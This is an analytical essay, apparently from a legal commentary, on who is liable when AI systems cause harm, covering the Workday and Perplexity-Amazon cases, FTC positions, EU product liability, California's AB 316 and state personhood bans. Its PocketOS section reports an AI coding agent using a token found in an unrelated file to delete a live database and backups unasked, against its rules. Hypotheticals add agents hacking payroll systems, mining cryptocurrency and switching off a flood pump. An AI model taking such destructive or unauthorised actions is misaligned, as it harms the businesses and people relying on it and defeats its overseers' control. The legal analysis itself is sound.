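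In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action open to applicants aged forty and over. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that it covers only people whose applications went through Workday's AI because the employer had switched those features on. In June 2026 a judge again refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the collective has more than 15,000 members and that Workday asked the court in November to break it up. The next hearing is on 9 March 2027.

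Calling Workday an agent made it a possible defendant, but proving the case against it may be harder. The applicants asked for the applicant data of the employers that use Workday, and the court refused because the data is in password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts forbid it to access freely. Strydom adds that Workday can also withhold its bias tests of one tool as legally privileged, since its lawyers commissioned them to give legal advice.

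### Who was shopping on Amazon?

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional Assistant that can shop for the user. Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon tried to block the Assistant, sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter, and then sued under the CFAA, the federal hacking statute, and a similar California law.

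The customer had asked the Assistant to shop for her, but in March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney thought her permission probably didn't override Amazon's refusal, and ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's store. A precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company had entered Facebook with users' permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The appeal court compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box but brings a shotgun to the bank, which can turn him away despite the friend's permission.

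Stockopedia reports that at the appeal hearing in the Amazon case in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested, as an analogy, that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On 4 August the court lifted the injunction on a narrower ground. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the judges found that only the user's browser, never Perplexity's servers, communicates with Amazon's servers. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the judges considered the Assistant "a tool, not a person". They concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help. Because the CFAA is also a criminal statute, they resolved doubts against liability, partly out of concern that Amazon's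 interpretation could make its customers criminals.

So the court decided that Perplexity, which Amazon had told to stay out, had probably never accessed the site itself. It did not decide that a customer's permission overrides a site owner's refusal. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling but stresses that it is narrow. The judges left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, and they confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. If those terms ban AI agents, a customer has no authority to let one use the site.

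Calling the Assistant a "tool" doesn't settle whose tool it is. The customer chooses the goal, but Perplexity's servers work out the steps. The court treated the tool as the customer's because of how the parts connect, so a different design could change the answer. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman warns of an "invisible line" beyond which the software's provider is the one acting. An AI agent that works for three days while its user's laptop is closed must run on someone else's servers, which would probably contact the shop directly. The ruling is also little help to OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, because no customer was giving the instructions.

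Workday and Perplexity both argued, in effect, that they only supplied software that somebody else used, but only Perplexity succeeded. Neither court thought that software could be a defendant. The outcomes differed mainly because the statutes do. Discrimination law includes agents in its definition of an employer, and courts read it broadly to protect applicants. Courts read a criminal hacking law narrowly, and liability under it depends on who gained entry to a computer.

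Amazon asked the full appeal court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeal judges (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The ruling would lose its factual basis if Amazon proved that Perplexity's servers do contact Amazon's.

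Amazon has also blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Customers see a message saying that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violates the conditions they agreed to. This wording presents the AI agent as the trespasser, but the conditions bind the customer, who may therefore be the one in breach.

### If the deployer were an employer

Nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system under present law, as Lavy and colleagues concluded for England. A legislature could change that. The legal scholar Anat Lior argued in 2020 for applying the rule for employers to AI, so that those who use an AI system would be strictly liable for the harm it does. Most of the reasons for making employers pay also apply to a bank that uses an AI agent. The bank profits from the work, can insure against accidents, and decides how much to delegate. Under Lior's rule, the victim wouldn't need evidence of how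 carefully the bank had tested or supervised its software.

Because software can't commit a wrong, the rule would need to be adapted. A statute could treat an AI agent's conduct as wrongful if the same conduct by a human employee would be. This would work for carelessness. A human employee who told the applicant's employer that she had defaulted on a debt, without checking the bank's own files, would be negligent, so the bank would be liable if its AI agent did the same. It would work less well for wrongs that require knowledge or intention, because someone would still have to decide what the imaginary employee knew.

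Control is a more serious problem. Employers answer for employees but usually not for independent contractors, who decide for themselves how to do a job. The bank could argue that an AI agent that chooses its own steps for two days resembles a contractor more than a clerk. This argument would be stronger the less the bank supervised the agent. A legislature that wrote only "treat AI agents as employees" might therefore reward banks for not watching them. The statute should make the bank liable because it deployed the AI agent, whether or not it controlled it.

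Employers are also liable only for what employees do within the scope of their work, but this limit is looser than the limits on authority to make contracts. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus and caused an accident, although his employer had expressly forbidden drivers to obstruct other buses. The company was still liable because he was doing its business, even though he did it badly. On that approach, a bank whose AI agent broke into a payroll system to confirm a salary couldn't avoid liability just by showing that its instructions prohibited hacking.

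The bank would have a better defence if the AI agent did something unrelated to its task. Under the Restatement, an employee acts outside the scope of employment when pursuing an independent course of conduct with no intention of serving the employer. If the AI agent stopped working on the loan and used a stranger's computers to mine cryptocurrency, the bank would argue that this had nothing to do with its business. A court would then be asking about the software's purposes, and victims would be most likely to have no one to sue when an AI agent had strayed furthest from its task. It would be better to ask whether the harm resulted from the access and abilities the bank gave the AI agent.

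A human employee usually has one employer, which hires, trains and can dismiss her. With an AI agent, the developer does most of the training and the bank only chooses and configures the product. If the bank alone is liable, the developer has a reason to fix a dangerous fault only if its customers can demand a fix or make it share the cost. A large bank can negotiate for those terms, but a small landlord with a standard contract probably can't. Making the developer liable too, as Mobley is trying to do with Workday, would give it a reason to fix the fault that doesn't depend on its customers' contracts.

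The comparison is least convincing for consumers. Someone who asks an AI agent to book a holiday would become its employer, with unlimited liability for whatever it did, even unsupervised. Consumers profit little from the arrangement, can't inspect the software and probably have no insurance for it. A legislature that adopted the rule would have good reason to confine it to businesses.

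## When AI is called a "tool" or a "product"

Most people would call a program that books their holiday a tool or a product rather than call themselves its employer. Both words are instrumental framing, and neither makes the software look like the wrongdoer, but "tool" draws attention to the user and "product" to the maker. A passer-by hit by a carpenter's hammer would sue the carpenter if he dropped it, but the manufacturer if the head flew off because the handle was badly made. In the loan example, "the bank used a scoring tool" points to the bank, while "the bank bought a faulty scoring product" points to the firm that built the product.

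"Product" also has more legal effect than "tool", because strict liability for defects applies only to products. Calling AI a "tool" seldom triggers a legal rule and mostly affects how people see the facts.

### The FTC chairman's objection

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, prefers the word "tool". *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he promised to keep opposing "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" throughout his time as chairman. Ferguson argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan) interprets this as a criticism of companies that use anthropomorphic language to shield themselves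 from liability.

Ferguson also claimed that when AI companies have said a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails (records of what the system received and did) later showed that it had followed its instructions.

According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson would first see whether product liability and consumer protection law are enough before considering new laws. So he calls AI a "tool", which suggests that users are responsible, while relying partly on product liability law, which is about makers. This causes no trouble in the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI both built and ran the models. It matters much more when one company makes the software and another gives it instructions.

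### The maker of a multipurpose tool

Exactly two years before the Austin event, Ferguson had defended such a maker, Rytr. It sold a package of more than 40 AI writing tools, one of which generated customer reviews from a few keywords. Subscribers paying $29 a month could generate unlimited reviews. The FTC, then under a Democratic chair, accused Rytr of giving its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive consumers, and Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature.

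The doctrine behind that phrase goes back to 1922, when the Supreme Court ruled against a clothing company that had falsely labelled its goods as wool. The retailers who bought the goods knew the truth, but the company had given them the means to deceive shoppers. In this branch of law, the word "instrumentalities" is used to hold the supplier responsible, whereas in agency law the *Restatement* used the same word to make the user answerable for a computer program.

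Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the FTC's complaint did not identify any fake review published with Rytr's help. Customers could also use the tool honestly, by starting from a generated draft and correcting it. He pointed out that pencils, printers and word processors can help people lie, and that the Supreme Court had refused to hold the maker of the Betamax video recorder liable for its customers' illegal copying. He accepted that a supplier can be liable for a product with both lawful and unlawful uses, but only if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

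On the same day, he supported an FTC case against DoNotPay, a company accused of deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. After he became chairman, he and the only other commissioner then in office set aside the Rytr order as contrary to the public interest, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). A law-firm commentary from Inside Privacy interprets that decision as reflecting his view that the agency should use its long-standing powers to police AI providers for misrepresentation.

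The dissent and the Austin remarks both hold the person who directs the tool responsible for the result, and the maker responsible for its own lies and for wrongs it had reason to expect. But the dissent is about a dishonest customer, and it offers little guidance on an honest customer whose AI agent does something harmful that she never asked for.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, reports that the agent encountered a mismatched credential, looked for an access token (a string of characters that works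 like a password), and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, that held the live customer database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not prompt for confirmation.

The next morning, a Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could access was three months old, so he spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

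Had anyone told the AI agent to do this? Crane writes that nobody had. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side and agrees that the AI agent "wasn't told to delete a database". Customer and supplier had every reason to blame each other, so their agreement on this point is good evidence. PocketOS had also given the AI agent written safety rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the output quoted a rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested. (Read literally, that rule covers only commands for git, a program that tracks changes to code, and so doesn't mention storage volumes. Few people would think this much of an excuse.)

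If "told" means "instructed", the incident is a counterexample to Ferguson's claim. However, he was talking about AI companies' excuses, and here a customer described the software as acting on its own. The claim is easier to defend if "told" includes whatever the software was technically able to do. Brinsa takes this view, arguing that the AI agent broke its rules but "never exceeded the access it had been handed".

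"Handed" is too strong, though. By Crane's account, PocketOS created the token to add and remove web domains, didn't know it could also delete data, and never supplied it for this task. A cleaner who finds a filing cabinet key in a drawer can open the cabinet, but her employer hasn't given her permission to. Abdelwahab concedes that the token gave the widest access Railway offers and that Railway's set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious.

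An audit trail would have been useful here, though not in the way Ferguson suggested. It would have shown a valid token, a valid command and no human request for the deletion. That is enough to identify the weak points at PocketOS, Cursor and Railway, but not to attribute the deletion to a person's order.

Railway's account also mixes its descriptions of the AI. Abdelwahab writes that the AI agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step", and in the next sentence that a "next word predictor" will do what a next word predictor does. Neither description mentions that Railway's dashboard delayed such deletions for 48 hours while its programming interface carried them out at once. But Abdelwahab explains this difference elsewhere in the post, and Railway has since removed the difference. Tom's Hardware wrote that the company appeared to admit some culpability.

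Calling the AI agent a tool suggests that PocketOS is responsible, because it was using the agent. This helps the rental firms, which had a contract with PocketOS and had probably never dealt with Cursor or Railway. It doesn't help PocketOS, which would have to pursue one of several makers to recover its own losses. Anthropic developed the model, the company behind Cursor built the coding software around it, and Railway ran the system that carried out the command. Crane mainly blames the last two. Their contracts with PocketOS would probably matter more to any claim than whether the agent is called a "tool" or a "product".

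### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC can investigate these companies without deciding whether AI is a "tool" or a "product", because its main statute prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices by almost any business. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the start of the FTC's AI inquiry to the summer of 2026, before Ferguson's remarks. A spokesperson confirmed the inquiry at the end of September, according to Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan mentions reports that the inquiry also covers METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

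Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the subpoenas that followed in October run to 50 pages for each company. In them, the FTC asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

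The request for marketing materials fits Ferguson's record best. In a deception case, the FTC compares what a company said with what it sold, as it did in DoNotPay. Crane makes the same kind of complaint about Cursor, quoting its documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that "can stop" commands that would alter or destroy live systems. The company could reply that "can" does not mean "will", and the FTC would have to show that a reasonable customer was likely to be misled.

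An unfairness case would go further towards treating AI as a product, because it could be based on missing safeguards even if the company had never promised any. The FTC would then have to prove substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. According to Curi, Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. An order requiring such changes would be directed at Anthropic as the maker of the models. For now, the agency is only collecting evidence, and Ferguson's remarks in Austin do not bind courts.

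### An app as a product

Private claimants don't need to wait for the FTC if a court accepts that software is a product. American product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have usually refused to extend it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia. The appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable for it.

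*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) concerned how this distinction applies to a chatbot. Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which she alleged had contributed technology and support to the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, let most of the case proceed, including the strict liability claims for defective design and failure to warn.

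Conway treated the app as a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in the app itself, not from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of proper age checks, of a way to report problems, and of a way for users to exclude indecent content. Garcia also alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem like real people. This allegation of anthropomorphism concerned the product's design, whereas such complaints are usually about how people describe AI.

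The line between the app and its expressions is easy to apply to age checks but much harder to apply to the conversations. Conway reasoned that the harmful exchanges were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A defence lawyer could answer that everything a language model produces depends on its design, which is largely a tendency to produce some words and not others. If that reasoning applies to every harmful sentence, it leaves little of the exception for ideas.

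The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the characters' output. Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. A later court could still find that the First Amendment limits what a jury may call a defect. The ruling shows that a claim of this kind can survive a motion to dismiss, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

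### Europe's revised directive

The European Union has settled by legislation that software is a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024) replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers software whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and it treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Its preamble states that information is not a product, so European judges will face the problem Conway faced.

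A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose that in 2027 a family in France buys a household robot like the one in the Law Commission's example, and the robot injures their infant.

The robot might have learned a new route through the house that passes too close to the cot. Under the directive, courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The manufacturer could still say the robot taught itself the route, but this would now support the family's case and would not be a defence.

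Under the 1985 law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided that this was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can send updates has that control, so it can't justify leaving a known danger in its robots on the ground that it sold them long ago.

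Responsibility can move to someone else who makes a "substantial modification" to a product. A company that retrains the robots to mind children and offers them for that purpose, without the original manufacturer's involvement, may legally become their manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and must also add to the danger. According to the preamble, a system's continuous learning can itself be a substantial modification. After a substantial modification, the product counts as newly supplied, which restarts the ordinary ten-year limit on claims.

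It is less clear whether a deployer modifies a general-purpose AI agent by writing its instructions and connecting it to new systems. A developer that sells an AI agent for any office task has arguably foreseen nearly everything a customer might do with it. If so, the developer will find it hard to pass the role of manufacturer to anyone.

The family still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive helps with evidence. Once they have made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows. The court must presume a defect if any of these is true:

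- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence;
- the robot broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury;
- the injury resulted from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. The family could therefore win even if the manufacturer had taken every reasonable precaution and nobody could find the cause, whereas a negligence claim would probably fail.

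### Losses that the directive leaves out

The directive does not help a loan applicant who is wrongly refused, however bad the software was. It compensates individuals for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Under its preamble, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. The directive therefore also does not cover the money that Jake Moffatt overpaid for his flights.

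A European company in PocketOS's position would do no better, because only natural persons can claim under the directive and it excludes data used for professional purposes. The rental firms would fail for the same reasons. A driver left without a car would have lost only money and time, which the directive does not cover. Although the directive counts software as a "product", it still does not cover most of what an AI agent can damage in an office.

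The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have applied to fault-based claims for any loss that national law already recognised, so it could have helped a victim of discrimination. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The claimant would still have had to establish the fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew the proposal later that year. Claims for financial loss therefore depend on each country's law.

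US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue developers for defective design, failure to warn and other product claims. A deployer could be liable in the developer's place if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law, so claimants still depend on state law and on rulings like Conway's.

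### When nothing is broken

The main objection to "product" is that liability requires a defect, and a general-purpose system can cause harm while working exactly as designed. PocketOS is an example. The model generated plausible commands, as it was meant to. The token gave the access that Railway's system had assigned to it. Railway's interface carried out an authenticated request, as it had always done for customers' automated scripts. Engineers examining any of these parts separately might find nothing broken.

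Traditional product cases compare one bad item with thousands of good ones. A car with a cracked brake differs from the others on the production line, but every customer of a language model uses the same model. If one harmful answer proves a defect, the model is defective for everybody, including the millions for whom it works well. American courts usually examine a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm. For a language model, the alternative might be a different training run, and no expert can say with much confidence that it would have prevented one particular sentence. The objection that one harmful answer shouldn't make the whole model defective resembles Ferguson's complaint in the Rytr case that possible misuse doesn't make a useful tool illegal.

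One reply is that a product can be defective under the European test without being broken, if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. This is right, but the dispute then becomes about what people are entitled to expect. If everyone knows that AI systems make mistakes, a manufacturer will say that nobody was entitled to expect better. It may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, a defence that the directive keeps but individual countries may restrict. The preamble's remark about unexpected behaviour counts against both arguments, but a preamble guides interpretation and does not create a rule by itself.

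A more practical reply is to look for the defect in the systems around the model. Garcia's lawyers did this with age checks, and it works even better for PocketOS. Railway's dashboard already had the 48-hour delay, so a safer design for the programming interface was plainly feasible before the accident. A claimant would not have to explain why the model generated the command, or rely on Railway's later repair, which American rules of evidence usually prevent her from using to prove a defect. The same reasoning applies to Crane's demands for tokens with narrower powers and for confirmations that an AI agent can't supply itself.

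This reply is weaker when the harm comes only from what a system says. If a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose, there may be no delay or permission requirement that would have prevented this without making the product useless. A court could compare error rates instead. A system that gives dangerous doses ten times as often as its competitors looks defective even if nobody can explain any single error. But under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, and even the least dangerous system on the market will harm some patients. Under a rule based on defects, those patients might recover nothing from its maker and would have to claim against whoever was using it, such as a clinic that passed on the dose without checking.

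## When the system itself is said to be responsible

A clinic that passed on a wrong dose calculated by software might argue that the software acted autonomously, so nobody at the clinic was to blame. It might even argue that the software is a legal person, liable for its own mistakes. If a court accepted either argument, the patient might be left with a claim against a program that owns nothing. California has barred the autonomy argument in civil cases, and several American states have passed or proposed laws that deny AI legal personhood.

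### When an intervening act excuses a defendant

A careless person isn't always liable for everything that follows. Suppose a contractor leaves a trench in a pavement unfenced. If a jogger bumps a pedestrian into the trench, the contractor is still liable, because accidental bumps are one of the things that make an unfenced trench dangerous. If a man deliberately throws an enemy into it, a court may well treat the attack as an intervening cause and hold only the attacker responsible. The Law Commission describes an intervening cause as something unconnected with the defendant's conduct that would make it unjustifiable to hold the defendant responsible for the result. It can be a natural event, such as a freak storm, as well as a human act.

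An AI system's behaviour doesn't fit this doctrine well, because the deployer chose to run the system and so its behaviour is connected with the deployer's conduct. Arguing that the AI acted by itself is as weak a defence as a dog owner arguing that the dog bit someone of its own accord. A defendant has a better chance arguing that the system did something so strange that no reasonable person would have foreseen it.

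### AB 316, clause by clause

California Assemblymember Maggy Krell introduced AB 316 in January 2025. The Assembly gave final approval in September by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code.

Subdivision (a) defines AI as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and can infer from its input how to generate outputs. In May 2025, staff of the Assembly's privacy committee read this as covering everything from search engines to the most advanced models. They also wrote that AI systems "are not responsible actors; they are tools", a few pages after quoting a description of "autonomous decision-making" by such systems. The statute is consistent with AI being autonomous and only bars one legal use of that description.

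Under subdivision (b), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

The three verbs cover most of the supply chain. Krell's original bill mentioned only those who "developed or used" AI, so a firm that had retrained someone else's model for a customer could have argued it had done neither. "Used" also covers a hospital, a bank or a consumer whose AI agent books a holiday. A shop that only resells household robots does none of the three, so the clause doesn't stop it from arguing that the robot acted autonomously, though ordinary product liability law would probably apply to it anyway.

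The bar also applies only to what "the defendant" may assert. A plaintiff can still tell the jury that a system ran for three days with nobody in control, as evidence that the defendant should have supervised it.

Subdivision (b) does not itself make anyone liable. The plaintiff must still prove duty, breach, causation and damage, or whatever else her claim requires. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told senators that the bill would not make plaintiffs' cases easier to prove.

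### Why the legislature added exceptions

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, complained in May 2025 that the bill would remove arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and so risked imposing strict liability. The committee's staff answered that the bill left the basis for liability unchanged.

By June, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had a more precise objection. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, they understood the bill's aim but feared that a judge might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or somebody else's fault. The committee replied that the bill only stopped defendants from asserting that AI had caused the harm on its own, and that defendants could still present relevant evidence to rebut the plaintiff's case.

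The amendments of 2 September added that answer to the statute. The Senate's floor analysis describes them as a clarification, and their wording closely follows the objection. Under subdivision (c), a defendant may still present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

The drafting is slightly muddled. An affirmative defence, such as an expired time limit, defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves everything she has to. Causation and foreseeability are usually part of what the plaintiff must prove, so evidence about them isn't an affirmative defence. A judge will probably allow the evidence either way, because the committee promised it would be allowed.

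More seriously, the record is inconsistent about foreseeability. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), which staff prepared for the final vote, says defendants might argue that an AI system "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose", but the enacted text expressly keeps evidence of foreseeability. Plaintiffs' lawyers will surely quote the staff's sentence. However, it predates the amendments. The privacy committee's staff had already quoted it in May, when the bill had no exceptions. A court should give more weight to the enacted text.

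### A flooded basement

Suppose a landlord in Sacramento uses an AI agent to reduce a building's electricity bill. During a long weekend, the agent switches off a basement pump that has not run for forty days. It rains, the basement floods, and a tenant loses furniture worth $80,000. She sues the landlord for negligence.

AB 316 bars the landlord from pleading that nobody told the AI agent to touch the pump and that it acted alone. He can still plead that no reasonable landlord would have foreseen that energy-saving software would switch off a flood pump. The same facts would support both pleas, namely that he never gave such an instruction, that the same software had run 200 buildings for two years without touching a pump, and that the developer had never considered the possibility either.

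So the jury still hears nearly all the evidence, but must use it to answer a different question. Suppose the software's set-up screen had included a field for listing equipment that the AI agent must never switch off, and the landlord had left it blank. The agent would still have acted alone, so a jury that accepted autonomy as a defence could have excused him. But an argument that the harm was unforeseeable would fail, because the screen had warned him of the risk.

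If there were no such screen, and the manual promised that the software controlled only lights and heating, the landlord might win, and the tenant would be no better off than before AB 316. She would have to pursue the developer for a false promise or an unsafe design. If she sues both, the landlord can use subdivision (c) to argue that most of the fault was the developer's. He can't ask the jury to assign a share of the fault to the AI agent, because that would amount to asserting the barred defence.

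A lot depends on how broadly the court describes the risk. It is easy to foresee that software for saving electricity might turn off something a building needs, but much harder to foresee that it would turn off this pump on this weekend. English courts don't require the exact mechanism to be foreseeable, which favours the tenant. The Law Commission worries that every harm from AI might then count as foreseeable, because people already expect AI systems to do unexpected things. The landlord would still escape liability if he had taken reasonable care, so this wouldn't be the strict liability that TechNet feared. The whole case would then depend on what reasonable care required.

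AB 316 therefore changes less than its wording suggests. It prevents a careless defendant from blaming the software and keeps that tempting argument out of closing speeches to juries, but it doesn't help the victim of an accident that nobody could reasonably have anticipated.

### Has anyone used the defence?

The privacy committee's staff called the autonomy argument a "theoretical defense" that nobody seemed to have used in California and that would probably fail. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers have tried it. The Senate committee's only example of an attempt was the Air Canada chatbot case, as the BBC inaccurately reported it. This evidence suggests that the legislature was acting against a future risk.

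No published ruling appears to have applied AB 316 yet. The nonprofit LASST relies on it in its suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and that case may produce the first. A judge there might have to decide whether "we could not have known that the models would leave the test" is a permitted argument about foreseeability, as it appears to be under subdivision (c), or the barred argument reworded.

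### Utah's rule on generative AI

Utah had passed a narrower rule, *S.B. 149*, in 2024. Under it, a business accused of breaking a consumer protection statute cannot defend itself on the ground that generative AI "made the violative statement", "undertook the violative act" or "was used in furtherance of the violation". The rule covers only generative AI and only the statutes that Utah's consumer protection division enforces. It remained in the Utah Code after amendments in 2026, and no published ruling seems to have applied it either.

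The first two phrases are agentive, while the third treats the AI as a tool, so a business gains nothing by choosing one description over the other. California's statute uses only the agentive description and qualifies it with "autonomously", which it doesn't define. A defendant there could try to argue that its system followed instructions badly and so didn't act autonomously, although that would draw attention to whoever wrote the instructions.

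Utah's rule has no list of exceptions and probably doesn't need one, because it only prevents a shop from arguing in its defence that the chatbot, not the shop, made the statement. It leaves the rest of the consumer statute unchanged. If the statute penalises only a seller who knew that a statement was false, the state must still prove that someone at the shop knew.

The Utah Legislature has since passed a similar rule for defamation. Under *S.B. 256*, passed in 2026, defendants cannot defend a libel or slander claim on the ground that someone created the communication with generative AI. The rule would not have changed the outcome of Mark Walters's claim against OpenAI in Georgia, which failed on other grounds.

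Utah's criminal code uses the strongest agentive language. Under *Utah § 76-2-107* (2024), a person may be guilty if he "intentionally prompts or otherwise causes a generative artificial intelligence to commit the offense". The software "commits" the crime, but only the person can be convicted of it. The verb doesn't weaken accountability because the same sentence identifies who is guilty. However, because the section requires the person to act "intentionally", it is unlikely to cover a company whose AI agent broke into a computer when nobody wanted it to.

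### Laws against AI personhood

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and duties. Companies are legal persons, and so are a river in New Zealand and some temples in India. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) reports that experts wrote an open letter opposing the European Parliament's 2017 idea of "electronic persons", and that the EU's own advisory bodies also rejected it. The European Economic and Social Committee warned of moral hazard, meaning that companies would take less care if a robot bore the loss.

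American legislators have since moved to rule the idea out. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted laws denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status.

Idaho was the first state to ban AI personhood, in 2022, with a single sentence stating that environmental elements, AI, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, recounts that the sponsor warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Liability for software was not the main concern. Utah's 2024 ban forbids courts, the legislature and other public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, weather, plants and astronomical objects. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for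 Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenges it as vague and unconstitutional.

Counts of these laws vary because some counts include laws that aren't bans. The Regulatory Review includes a 2023 North Dakota law, but Liebman points out that the legislature removed the prohibition and enacted only a general definition of "person".

Results in 2026 have been mixed. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, but it seems to have stalled, since High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) describes a law on AI in schools as one of the few exceptions to the state's lack of AI rules. Tennessee's legislature passed SB 837, which excludes AI, algorithms and machines from the meaning of "person" and "life" in state law. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it, although The Regulatory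 Review still listed the bill as pending in June.

### Removing one defendant without naming another

If the basement had flooded in Idaho, the tenant could not have sued the AI agent, with or without the state's ban. The ban doesn't mention landlords or developers, so to hold either liable she would still need to prove negligence or a defective product.

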